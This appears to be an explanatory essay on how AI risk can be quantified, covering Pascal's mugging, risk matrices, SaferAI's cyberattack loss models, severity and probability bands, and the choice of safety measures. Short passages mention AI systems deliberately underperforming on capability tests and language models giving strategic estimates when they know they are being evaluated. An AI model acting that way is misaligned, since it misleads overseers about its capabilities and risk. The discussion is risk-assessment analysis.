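Anthoff and Tol tested the disputed dismal theorem by estimating the tail index for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, in three widely used climate-economy models. Results from two models did not support the theorem. Results from the third supported it when Anthoff and Tol gave future losses almost as much weight as present ones. When they pooled previously published estimates, they could not reject the theorem. Climate economists have decades of such estimates and still can't settle the question, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a reliable estimate of the average loss from AI.

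### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

A related objection is that expected harm lets very unlikely disasters dominate a decision if they are big enough. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates the same problem with a large benefit. A mugger who claims to have magic powers asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him with extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion, and he values his wallet at one happy day. The mugger therefore promises 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives an expected return of 100 days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. The name "Pascal's mugging" comes from a 2007 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

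Philosophers call the general principle fanaticism. It holds that a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, is better than any guaranteed benefit, however large, if the prize is big enough. Applied to harm, it means a regulator should accept a guaranteed disaster to remove a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a sufficiently larger one.

Most people find it absurd to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous benefit to a near-certain modest one, but this preference is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. Later tickets multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999 each time. Each trade seems reasonable, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the holder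 almost certainly dies that night.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices must do one of three things. It can accept the final ticket, which they call recklessness. It can reject some trade along the way, no matter how much larger the payoff or how slight the loss of probability, which they call timidity. Or it can deny that the last ticket must be better than the first if each is better than the one before. They mostly set the third option aside. Most replies to the mugger are forms of timidity.

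One reply is to put a limit on utility. If no outcome can be more than a million times as good as a happy day, the mugger can't offer enough to justify the price. A similar limit on badness would stop very unlikely disasters from outweighing everything else. But such a limit implies that extra years of suffering become less bad as they accumulate, which Beckstead and Thomas doubt. A limit also makes choices depend on distant events. If many wonderful lives in other galaxies had already brought the total near its maximum, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be worth almost nothing.

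Another reply is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In its simple form this fails, because anyone can make a probability small by describing the outcome in more detail. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000. A 1% chance of an AI catastrophe is well above it, but an analyst could split the catastrophe into 1,000 equally likely scenarios of 1 in 100,000 each and ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas suggest looking instead at the chance of an outcome at least as extreme as the one in question. For harm, that chance is the height of the exceedance curve, which splitting doesn't change.

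The repaired rule still handles disasters badly. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year, a regulator would give System C almost no weight, because its yearly chance of an accident is one in a million. If 1,000 companies each ran such a system and the regulator judged them one at a time, all of them would pass, although together they would have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing at least 10 million people. Wilkinson also disputes the argument that a threshold is justified because people can't be expected to calculate with perfect precision. If imprecision allows them to ignore a probability of ε, it is hard to see why it wouldn't allow them to ignore 2ε, then 3ε, and so on up to 1.

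Pascal could also have said that larger promises are less believable, as he does about money in Bostrom's story, where he thinks the mugger far less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. This defence defeats every offer only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows. A similar defence is that some other action might bring an equally vast reward, so the tiny chances cancel out. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, doubts that they would cancel exactly in every case and calls it suspiciously convenient to assume so. If they did not, a fanatic would have to keep looking for the small differences that remained.

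In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to keep most of what is useful about expected value while avoiding Pascal's mugging, by relying on a much weaker rule called stochastic dominance. Applied to harm, the rule favors one option over another if its exceedance curve is never higher and is somewhere lower, so that it is never more likely to cause a loss of any given size or larger. When two options are considered alone, their curves often cross, and the rule then doesn't rank them. But people are also very uncertain about how much good and bad the world contains for reasons unrelated to their choice. Tarsney shows that adding enough of this background uncertainty to both options can stop the curves from crossing, and the rule then favors the option with the better expected value. If that option's advantage depends on a small enough probability of an extreme outcome, the curves still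 cross and the rule doesn't require anyone to choose it. The result depends on how much background uncertainty a person has, which is hard to estimate.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues more simply that people managed without decision theory for most of history and can stop using it when huge values make it give bad results. This is sensible advice for responding to Pascal's mugging, but it is less helpful to a government that has to decide whether decision theory still works for a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction.

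Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and argues that the alternatives are worse and that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence because they are so often wrong. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and jurors were as ready to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. But intuition is only part of the case against fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless theory would also prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite payoff to any finite benefit. A person who followed it consistently might do little except pursue infinite payoffs.

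In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that a range of attitudes to extreme risks can be rational, and that only the most thorough versions of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational. If that is right, two officials could agree on every probability and death toll but disagree about whether to act, and both be rational.

How much of this applies to AI depends on what counts as severity. If only people alive today count, a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of extinction adds less than a millionth of a death to the expected harm, which is too little for a Pascal's mugging to work. The surveys' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are also far too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

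The problem returns when people count future generations and ask what one person can do. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if humanity's future could hold 10¹⁶ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* turns this reasoning into a new mugging, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint. The stranger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic. Few people would buy the pint for that reason, but it is harder to say how high the probability must be before the argument is a good one.

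### Risk matrices

Organizations that can't estimate expected harm often use a risk matrix, which puts probability and severity on separate axes. Rating each cell green, yellow or red then combines the two, but gives less information than their product would.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can put very different risks in the same cell, which Cox calls range compression, and can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. When the more severe hazards are less frequent, its ratings can be worse than random.

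Range compression is easiest to see at the top of the scale. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of research on the oil industry, describes a matrix whose highest category begins at $20 million. A loss of that size falls in the same category as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil-well blowout cost BP.

Krisper works through one of Cox's examples of a reversed rating. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. There are 16 ounces in a pound, so the weekly totals are:

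Small leak: 1 × 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces = 52.5 pounds

Large leak: 10 pounds

Under an American military standard, both leaks would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak's severity is "negligible", so its overall risk is medium. The large leak's severity is "marginal" or even "critical", so its risk is high. The machine with the small leak therefore gets the lower risk rating, even though it loses more than five times as much fuel. This is an error only if damage is proportional to the amount of fuel. If an ounce evaporates harmlessly and 10 pounds reach a river, the ranking is right and the expected number of pounds is misleading.

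Cox's result about negative correlation needs no such assumption about units. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, values above 0.5 count as "high", and all the hazards lie on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. The matrix rates a hazard medium if one value is high and low if neither is. A hazard with severity 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15, so it is rated medium, and its risk is 0.09 (0.6 × 0.15). A hazard with severity 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so it is rated low, but its risk is 0.14. Every hazard rated medium on this line has a smaller risk than every hazard rated low. Someone who used the matrix to pick the greater risk from a medium and a low hazard would always be wrong, while a random choice would be right half the time.

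Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in real data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread in Canada. They expected severe infections to be rarer, because safety measures concentrate on them, and found a correlation of −0.81 between severity and probability. The matrix showed range compression, with risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 in its low category. But it produced reversed ratings only after the researchers added four invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. Their severity scores, from 10 for the mildest viruses to 100,000 for HIV, were judgements, so the "true" risks they compared with the matrix were partly a matter of opinion.

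Better design can prevent the worst errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the conditions that Cox set. Every red risk should be larger than every green one, a small change in a hazard should not move it straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one three-by-three matrix meets all of them:

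| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

Even this matrix misranks some hazards. With equal bands from 0 to 1, a hazard with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 is rated yellow with a risk of about 0.12, while one with a probability of 0.3 and a severity of 0.95 is rated green with a risk of about 0.29. No choice of colours can fix this, because hazards with the same product lie along a curve and the cells have straight edges.

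The green bottom row is a serious drawback for catastrophic risks. It has to be green because the lowest probability band goes down to zero and so includes disasters with almost no expected harm. A matrix that reliably separates its highest risks from its lowest must therefore rate every very unlikely catastrophe as low, including System C. If an organization colours the corner for unlikely catastrophes red to draw attention to them, it can no longer trust that its red risks are larger than its green ones.

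Critics disagree about what to do with matrices. Krisper would replace them with numerical methods. JPT reports that researchers could find no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep them, because filling one in gets staff talking about what could go wrong and how prepared they are, and because the data needed for better methods are often missing. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk-management standards allow words, scores or numbers, depending on the purpose.

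A matrix is reasonable for a first pass through a long list of AI hazards, because it is quick and a well-designed one won't confuse the largest risks with the smallest. Vatanpour and colleagues set the condition that its output should be one input to a decision, never the decision itself. An organization could meet that condition by recording each hazard's probability and severity ratings as well as its colour, and by making a numerical estimate for every hazard in the highest severity column, however unlikely it looks.

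## Can AI risk be estimated as a full range of losses?

Kaplan and Garrick regarded risk as the whole curve of possible losses. Researchers have begun to build the models needed to draw such a curve for AI. So far, the most detailed ones give a wide range for the average yearly loss from a few kinds of cyberattack, but they don't yet give the chance of each size of loss.

These models come from SaferAI, the organization that scored companies' safety frameworks. In December 2025, its researchers described their approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, alongside results for nine kinds of attack.

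### Six steps from a test score to a yearly loss

The researchers calculate the harm from one kind of attack at a time. They use the earlier formula for cyberattacks, but split the number of attempts into two factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

The split matters because AI could draw in new attackers and also let existing ones work faster. The method has six steps:

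1. Choose the scenarios. Combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possibilities in one example. The researchers mostly keep those that are realistic, common in past data and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into parts that somebody can estimate, including the steps that must all succeed for an attack to work.
3. Estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI, from past incidents and published statistics.
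4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each part.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had AI that could solve harder and harder tasks from those tests.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution.

Step 2 matters because small improvements multiply. If an attack has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that experts may each imagine a different way of carrying them out, so their combined answers might not describe any real attack.

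The researchers had a specialist review each baseline. To test the reviews, they altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This suggests that the expert could spot altered figures, but it doesn't show that the unaltered ones were right.

In step 5, an expert reads a description of a hacking task and assumes it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full use of that system would be to complete one step of an attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty lets the model cover AI systems that don't exist yet. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

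### How guesses become a distribution

For each quantity, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss one another's answers and then revise their own, much as in the Delphi study.

The researchers then fit a curve to each answer. For a probability they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For a quantity such as the loss per attack they use a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its average is:

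mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks an attack most likely costs $1 million, and the fitted curve runs from $0.2 million to $6 million, with a mean of $1.7 million. Multiplying the experts' best guesses therefore understates the expected loss whenever the high values are further from the best guess than the low ones.

A computer combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. In each round, it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values. The results form the final distribution. Using one expert per round keeps the pessimists' high figures together, which avoids the error of averaging probability and severity across people who disagree. However, the simulation draws each of an expert's values independently, even though a higher chance of success would probably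 attract more attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges this simplification.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. The attackers' skill ranges from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states). The last column compares the expected loss when attackers use the best AI available in October 2025 to the baseline, where they have no useful AI.

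| Scenario | Attackers' skill | Expected loss with 2025's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing fraud | 1 | Higher (the largest increase) |
| Data theft | 2 | Higher |
| Sale of stolen log-in details | 2 | Higher |
| Knocking online services offline | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Disruption of a small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
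| Disruption of a large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher |
| State espionage | 5 | Lower |

All nine models measure harm only in dollars, although an attack on infrastructure could also kill people.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine accepted. Because there were ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates, and to do so twice. For the other scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

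They also estimated losses for a hypothetical AI system that could reliably do every task in the two sets of hacking tests they used. In October 2025, the best published scores on those tests were 55% and 12.5%. Total risk with this system was again significantly higher. AI models have since beaten much harder tests, such as AISI's Zero Energy network, so these higher estimates are probably more accurate for the end of 2026.

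The two decreases in the table deserve little weight. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the $1 million example, if the range shrinks to between $0.6 million and $1.4 million, the mean, or expected loss, falls by 41%, from $1.7 million to $1 million.

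### Which part of the risk did AI raise most?

No single factor rose most across the nine models. Murray and colleagues compared the four factors by dividing the total change among them using Shapley values, a game theory method for sharing out credit. When the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew. Suppose AI raises the number of attackers by 50%, attempts per attacker by 20%, the chance of success by 50% and the loss per success by 20%. The expected loss becomes 3.24 times as large (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.2). The number of attackers and the chance of success each account for about 34% of the change, and the other two factors for about 16% each.

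In the real models, a factor that drove the increase in one scenario could be unimportant in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor because, according to the simulated experts, more attempts raise the risk of being caught and require more equipment. With 2025's AI, the chance of success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. The total number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft. A developer that tested only whether its model makes attacks more likely to succeed would therefore miss much of the added risk in some scenarios.

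### How wide is the uncertainty?

In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the size of the risk depended heavily on who answered. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied to calculate the expected loss, so if three of them are each 55% lower, the expected loss is about one-eleventh as large. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Since simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues think those totals may be too low.

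The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps because one language model generated the answers for all five. They sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable AI system than for a less capable one, which makes no sense if the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

The human experts' estimates also had problems. Ideally, experts would give a wider range when their estimate is far from everyone else's, to allow for being wrong. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but it ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts seem to have been overconfident. One expert gave a figure only a third as large as the baseline, and may have overlooked the baseline.

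The ranges grew wider as the imagined AI became more capable. In the human experts' distribution for ransomware, at least three-quarters of the simulated totals were below the mean. No single factor explained most of the spread, so better data on any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the models are more useful for setting priorities and for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

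### A range of averages

The distributions from these models show how uncertain the experts are about the average loss per year, so even a very wide one is not a distribution of losses. System B, for example, has a 1% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. If everyone knew those figures for certain, the method would report exactly 10 deaths a year with no spread, although the actual toll in any year would be either zero or 1,000.

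*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives two examples of claims its method is meant to support. The first is 90% confidence that "the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion", which is the kind of result the simulation produces. The second is the probability that a year's damage exceeds some amount, which is a point on an exceedance curve and requires another stage of simulation.

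In that extra stage, the computer would simulate many separate years for each set of drawn values. Suppose one set implies an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, each costing $100 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but about 90% of the simulated years would have no loss, and most of the others would have a loss of $100 million. Repeating this for every set would produce the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. The researchers list this two-stage simulation as a possible extension.

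Estimating the full range of losses would also require a distribution for the loss from a single attack, including the rare enormous ones. The experts gave ranges only for the average loss. Murray and colleagues expect the loss per attack to be heavy-tailed and recommend modelling the tail separately, because people struggle to judge extremes intuitively. Without that work, the models are least useful for estimating the extreme losses that dominate catastrophic risk.

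### Bands instead of curves

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, take a broader and less detailed approach. Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear and aerospace industries' name for tracing how accidents could happen and estimating how likely and how bad they would be. In this version, assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect. For each item they write scenarios, both for a system that does something harmful well and for one that fails at something useful. They then place each scenario in one of six bands of severity:

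| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Four of the six rows imply $10 million per death, the same value of a statistical life as in the earlier examples. Row 4 implies only $1 million and row 6 only $0.8 million, so a smaller financial loss is enough to reach those two levels than if they also used $10 million per death.

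Each likelihood band covers a tenfold range, from "1 in 10 or more" down to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". A final band is for anything rarer than one in a trillion, which leaves a probability of one in a billion without a band. To estimate a likelihood, assessors can break it into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three steps have probabilities of 50%, 2% and 1%, multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000. But if an assessor knows each probability only to within a factor of ten, the result could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, which is as wide as three bands.

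A table then turns each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. The three imaginary systems have the same expected harm, but System A gets a 4 and System C a 5. System B gets a 5 or a 6, because its probability of 1 in 100 is on the border between two bands. The table also handles very unlikely catastrophes better than a simple risk matrix does. A catastrophe that kills at least 500 million people still gets a 6 if its probability is just above 1 in 100 million, and only the band below 1 in a trillion gets a 0.

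The bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they are hard to add up. Expected deaths can differ by a factor of 570 within a single cell of the table, such as the one for severity 3 and a 1-in-100 to 1-in-10 chance. The main result is the highest level that any scenario received, so a system with one scenario at level 6 gets the same result as a system with a hundred such scenarios. Assessors who still disagree after discussion take the cautious option of using the highest well-supported estimate, whereas SaferAI averages over experts. The framework also produces a grid that counts the scenarios in each pair of severity and probability bands, which is closer to a loss distribution than the single level is.

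The two methods suit different purposes. SaferAI's researchers say theirs may not work for gradual harms such as job losses, which the bands include. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They offer their method as a spreadsheet, which was in early testing when they described it.

### What happened to the Reactor Safety Study

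Both approaches come from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system. A fault tree starts with an accident, such as damage to a reactor's core, and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts with one failure and traces what happens next, depending on whether each safety system works.

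The study's method held up better than its main risk estimates. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the approach but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the executive summary and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread the problem. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

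After the accident, regulators used the trees more, mainly to find a plant's weak points and decide which repairs mattered most. In 1995, the commission adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment more widely to supplement fixed safety requirements such as backup systems. Regulators kept the method but treated the total with more caution, which is close to how Murray and colleagues want people to use their cyber models.

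AI is a harder case. Reactor engineers could list the ways a pump might fail and look up how often pumps had failed before, but Jackson and colleagues point out that there is no bounded list of the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

### Scenarios that nobody modelled

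In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto helped write the report, so it includes the modellers' own view of what remains unsolved. One of the main concerns they raise is that any set of scenarios covers only part of the risk. They conclude that many current models may give only a lower bound. A lower bound can be enough for comparing safeguards, but a regulator needs an upper bound to know whether the risk is below a limit.

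SaferAI's equations include a leak term, the chance that an attack succeeds by a route outside the model, which is similar to Kaplan and Garrick's category of "other" scenarios. Suppose the modelled routes have a 2% chance of success and all other routes together have a 3% chance. If the two are independent, the overall chance of success is 4.9% (1 − 0.98 × 0.97), well over twice the modelled 2%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* accepts that the term is important but sets it to zero for simplicity.

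Estimating the full range of losses from AI would be difficult because advanced AI has such a short track record. Even if a new kind of AI disaster had a 63% chance of happening each year, there would still be about a 5% chance of three years passing without one (0.37³). Fifty years without such a disaster would rule out a yearly chance above about 6% with 95% confidence. Both calculations assume that the yearly chance stays constant, which is doubtful while AI systems keep improving.

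SaferAI's researchers reply that they were looking only 12 months ahead, and that entirely new scenarios were probably a small part of the risk in that time. For cyberattacks, the little evidence since then supports them. Britain's cyber agency reported more AI-driven attacks in November 2026 but said that none of them exploited new weaknesses. The reply is much less convincing for longer periods or for AI systems that escape human control.

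Wisakanto and colleagues try to reduce the problem by having assessors search systematically for risks, instead of starting from those people already talk about. They don't claim this finds every risk, and they recommend leaving a margin for surprises.

### Loss of control and false precision

SaferAI's researchers believe their method can also handle loss of control, but two of its six steps become much harder. Step 3 has no natural baseline, because without advanced AI there is nothing to lose control of. Step 2 has little existing work to draw on because, according to Jackson and colleagues, loss of control has no equivalent to cybersecurity's standard public catalogue of attack stages. There are also no past cases from which to estimate frequencies.

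Adding detail to a model doesn't make up for missing data. Workshop participants worried that a complex model could give "a false sense of accuracy" when its results depend on poorly supported assumptions. The number of pairs of factors that might be correlated also grows quickly, from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. Most modellers assume that the factors are independent, though an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at others too.

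Modellers reasonably reply that vague words hide the same uncertainty without letting anyone examine it. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, its builders have to explain why, whereas someone who predicted a "significant" increase could argue about the word. For global catastrophes, Wisakanto and colleagues add that even a rough estimate can be enough to act on. If a catastrophe would kill 500 million people, a probability anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 means at least 50,000 expected deaths.

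Jackson and colleagues suggest building several simple models and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might give different estimates of yearly damage but the same result for which of three safeguards helps most, and a decision maker could need only that result.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence if they share a mistake. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that every estimate in its approach depends on the AI test scores being right. A test can miss abilities because the testers did too little to draw them out, or because the AI system deliberately performed badly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the tests have missed abilities that would make the risk ten times as large. The expected harm is then 2.8 times the reported figure (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). Averaging a hundred models that use the same scores would not correct this underestimate.

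Simulated experts raise a related problem because they are the same type of system as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues warn that as language models become more capable and more aware of being evaluated, their estimates may become biased or even strategic. This objection is stronger for loss of control than for ransomware, where analysts can compare some of the estimates with crime data.

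### Opponents who adapt

Attackers switch methods when one stops working, and companies improve their defences when attacks increase. Most risk models describe one typical attack against one fixed defence, and the workshop participants saw this as a serious limitation.

Murray and colleagues left out new defences because attackers usually adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI, because even the best models' safeguards could still be broken. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while missing scenarios lower them, so it is unclear whether the totals are too high or too low.

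The assumption about access would be easy to relax, and Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for access. If AI makes the expected loss 3.24 times as large for attackers who have it, but only 30% of them get past the safeguards, the total becomes 1.67 times as large (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3.24). The increase is then 67% instead of 224%. It is harder to find out whether the share who get past the safeguards is 30% or 90%.

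Changing defences are harder to include. Jackson and colleagues have proposed a different model for AI-enabled cyberattacks, which includes defensive measures as variables and estimates the probability of crossing a risk threshold. But it is a standard Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which influence runs only one way, so it can't represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Simulating each side's decisions over time could do that, but it would need many more uncertain inputs.

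A simpler answer is to revise the models often. Workshop participants wanted revisions not only on a fixed schedule but also after events such as the release of a much more capable AI system or a new type of attack. They doubted that the field had enough money and people to keep up.

### Do the estimates match real losses?

It is too early to say whether AI risk can be estimated as a full range of losses. An insurer can check a flood model against records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues found that AI risk models have no comparable records. The disasters these models describe haven't happened, and waiting for them in order to test the models would defeat the models' purpose.

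The checks so far have tested whether the estimates are consistent, not whether they are accurate. SaferAI's simulated experts gave answers within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the researchers described the same AI systems using scores from two different hacking tests. Their reasoning also closely matched that of one of two groups of human experts. The researchers acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

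At least one prediction can be checked against real attacks. A SaferAI ransomware model predicts that each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can do every task in one of the two hacking tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says the increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. The "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks reported by the British agency is consistent with the prediction but can't confirm it without a count of attacks per group.

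Even good counts would be hard to interpret. AI systems and cybercrime are both changing quickly, victims often don't disclose attacks, and incident records rarely show whether the attacker used AI. As AI spreads, it will also become harder to find a baseline of attacks carried out without it.

Researchers can test some parts of a model sooner. In an uplift study, novices attempt a task with or without help from AI, and the difference between the groups shows how much the AI contributes. SaferAI's researchers hope to publish predictions before such studies begin. This would test their estimates of the chance of success, but not their estimates of how many people would try an attack or how much damage it would do. Insurance claims could help test estimates of the damage from common attacks, but they would include few, if any, of the extreme losses that make up the tail.

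## Which decisions does each way of stating risk distort?

A hypothetical case shows how the form of a risk estimate can change a decision. In a given year, an AI model has a 5% chance of enabling a wave of fraud that costs $100 million and a 0.1% chance of enabling an attack on payment systems that costs $100 billion. For simplicity, assume the two never happen in the same year. The expected loss for the year is $105 million, with $5 million from the fraud and $100 million from the attack.

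The developer can afford one of three safety measures, which all cost the same:

- Measure A, stricter identity checks on customers, halves the chance of the fraud.
- Measure B, closer monitoring of accounts that do advanced cyber work, halves the chance of the attack.
- Measure C, a backup payment system, changes neither probability but limits the damage from the attack to $10 billion.

| | Chance of losing at least $100 million | At least $1 billion | At least $100 billion | Expected loss |
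|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | $105 million |
| Measure A | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | $102.5 million |
| Measure B | 5.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% | $55 million |
| Measure C | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0 | $15 million |

Someone who looks only at the chance of any harm will choose Measure A, which cuts it from 5.1% to 2.6%. A regulator who uses California's $1 billion floor will choose Measure B, because only B changes the chance of a loss above that amount. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss will choose Measure C, which reduces it by $90 million a year, compared with $50 million for B and $2.5 million for A. If the regulator raises the floor to $100 billion, the regulator will also choose Measure C, because it rules out a loss that large.

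None of the three would change whether the model crosses a capability threshold, since it can do the same things afterwards. Company frameworks call for safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but the threshold doesn't help a company choose which ones. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be too strict, because society's defences may prevent the harm.

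The full table contains everything the other forms leave out, but it doesn't determine which measure is best. No measure has the lowest figure in every column, so the exceedance curves cross. The choice depends on whether one loss of $100 billion is worse than a thousand losses of $100 million.

The 0.1% is also the least reliable number in the case. It doesn't affect the choice between B and C, because B removes half of the expected loss from the attack and C removes nine-tenths, whatever the attack's probability. But C saves more than A only if that yearly probability is above about 1 in 36,000 ($2.5 million ÷ $90 billion). If the true figure were 100 times lower than the estimate, at 1 in 100,000, Measure A would save the most.

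### Releasing a model

Suppose releasing the model would bring benefits worth $80 million a year. The release is worthwhile by expected loss with Measure B or C, but not with Measure A or no measure. A rule that allows at most a 0.05% yearly chance of losing $1 billion or more would permit release only with Measure B. It would forbid release with Measure C, even though the expected loss is $40 million lower than with Measure B.

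A threshold also gives a company no reason to improve once its model passes. If the rule allowed a 0.1% chance, the model would pass without any measures, and the company could skip Measure C even if it cost only $1 million. Many industries avoid this by setting two limits. Koessler and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which risk above the upper limit is unacceptable and risk between the two must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This means a company must normally adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics say the principle is vague and can stifle innovation.

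*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive produced for inspectors of chemical sites and has since withdrawn, mentions 10 as a suggested maximum ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio, a company close to the upper limit would have to adopt Measure C even if it cost $900 million a year.

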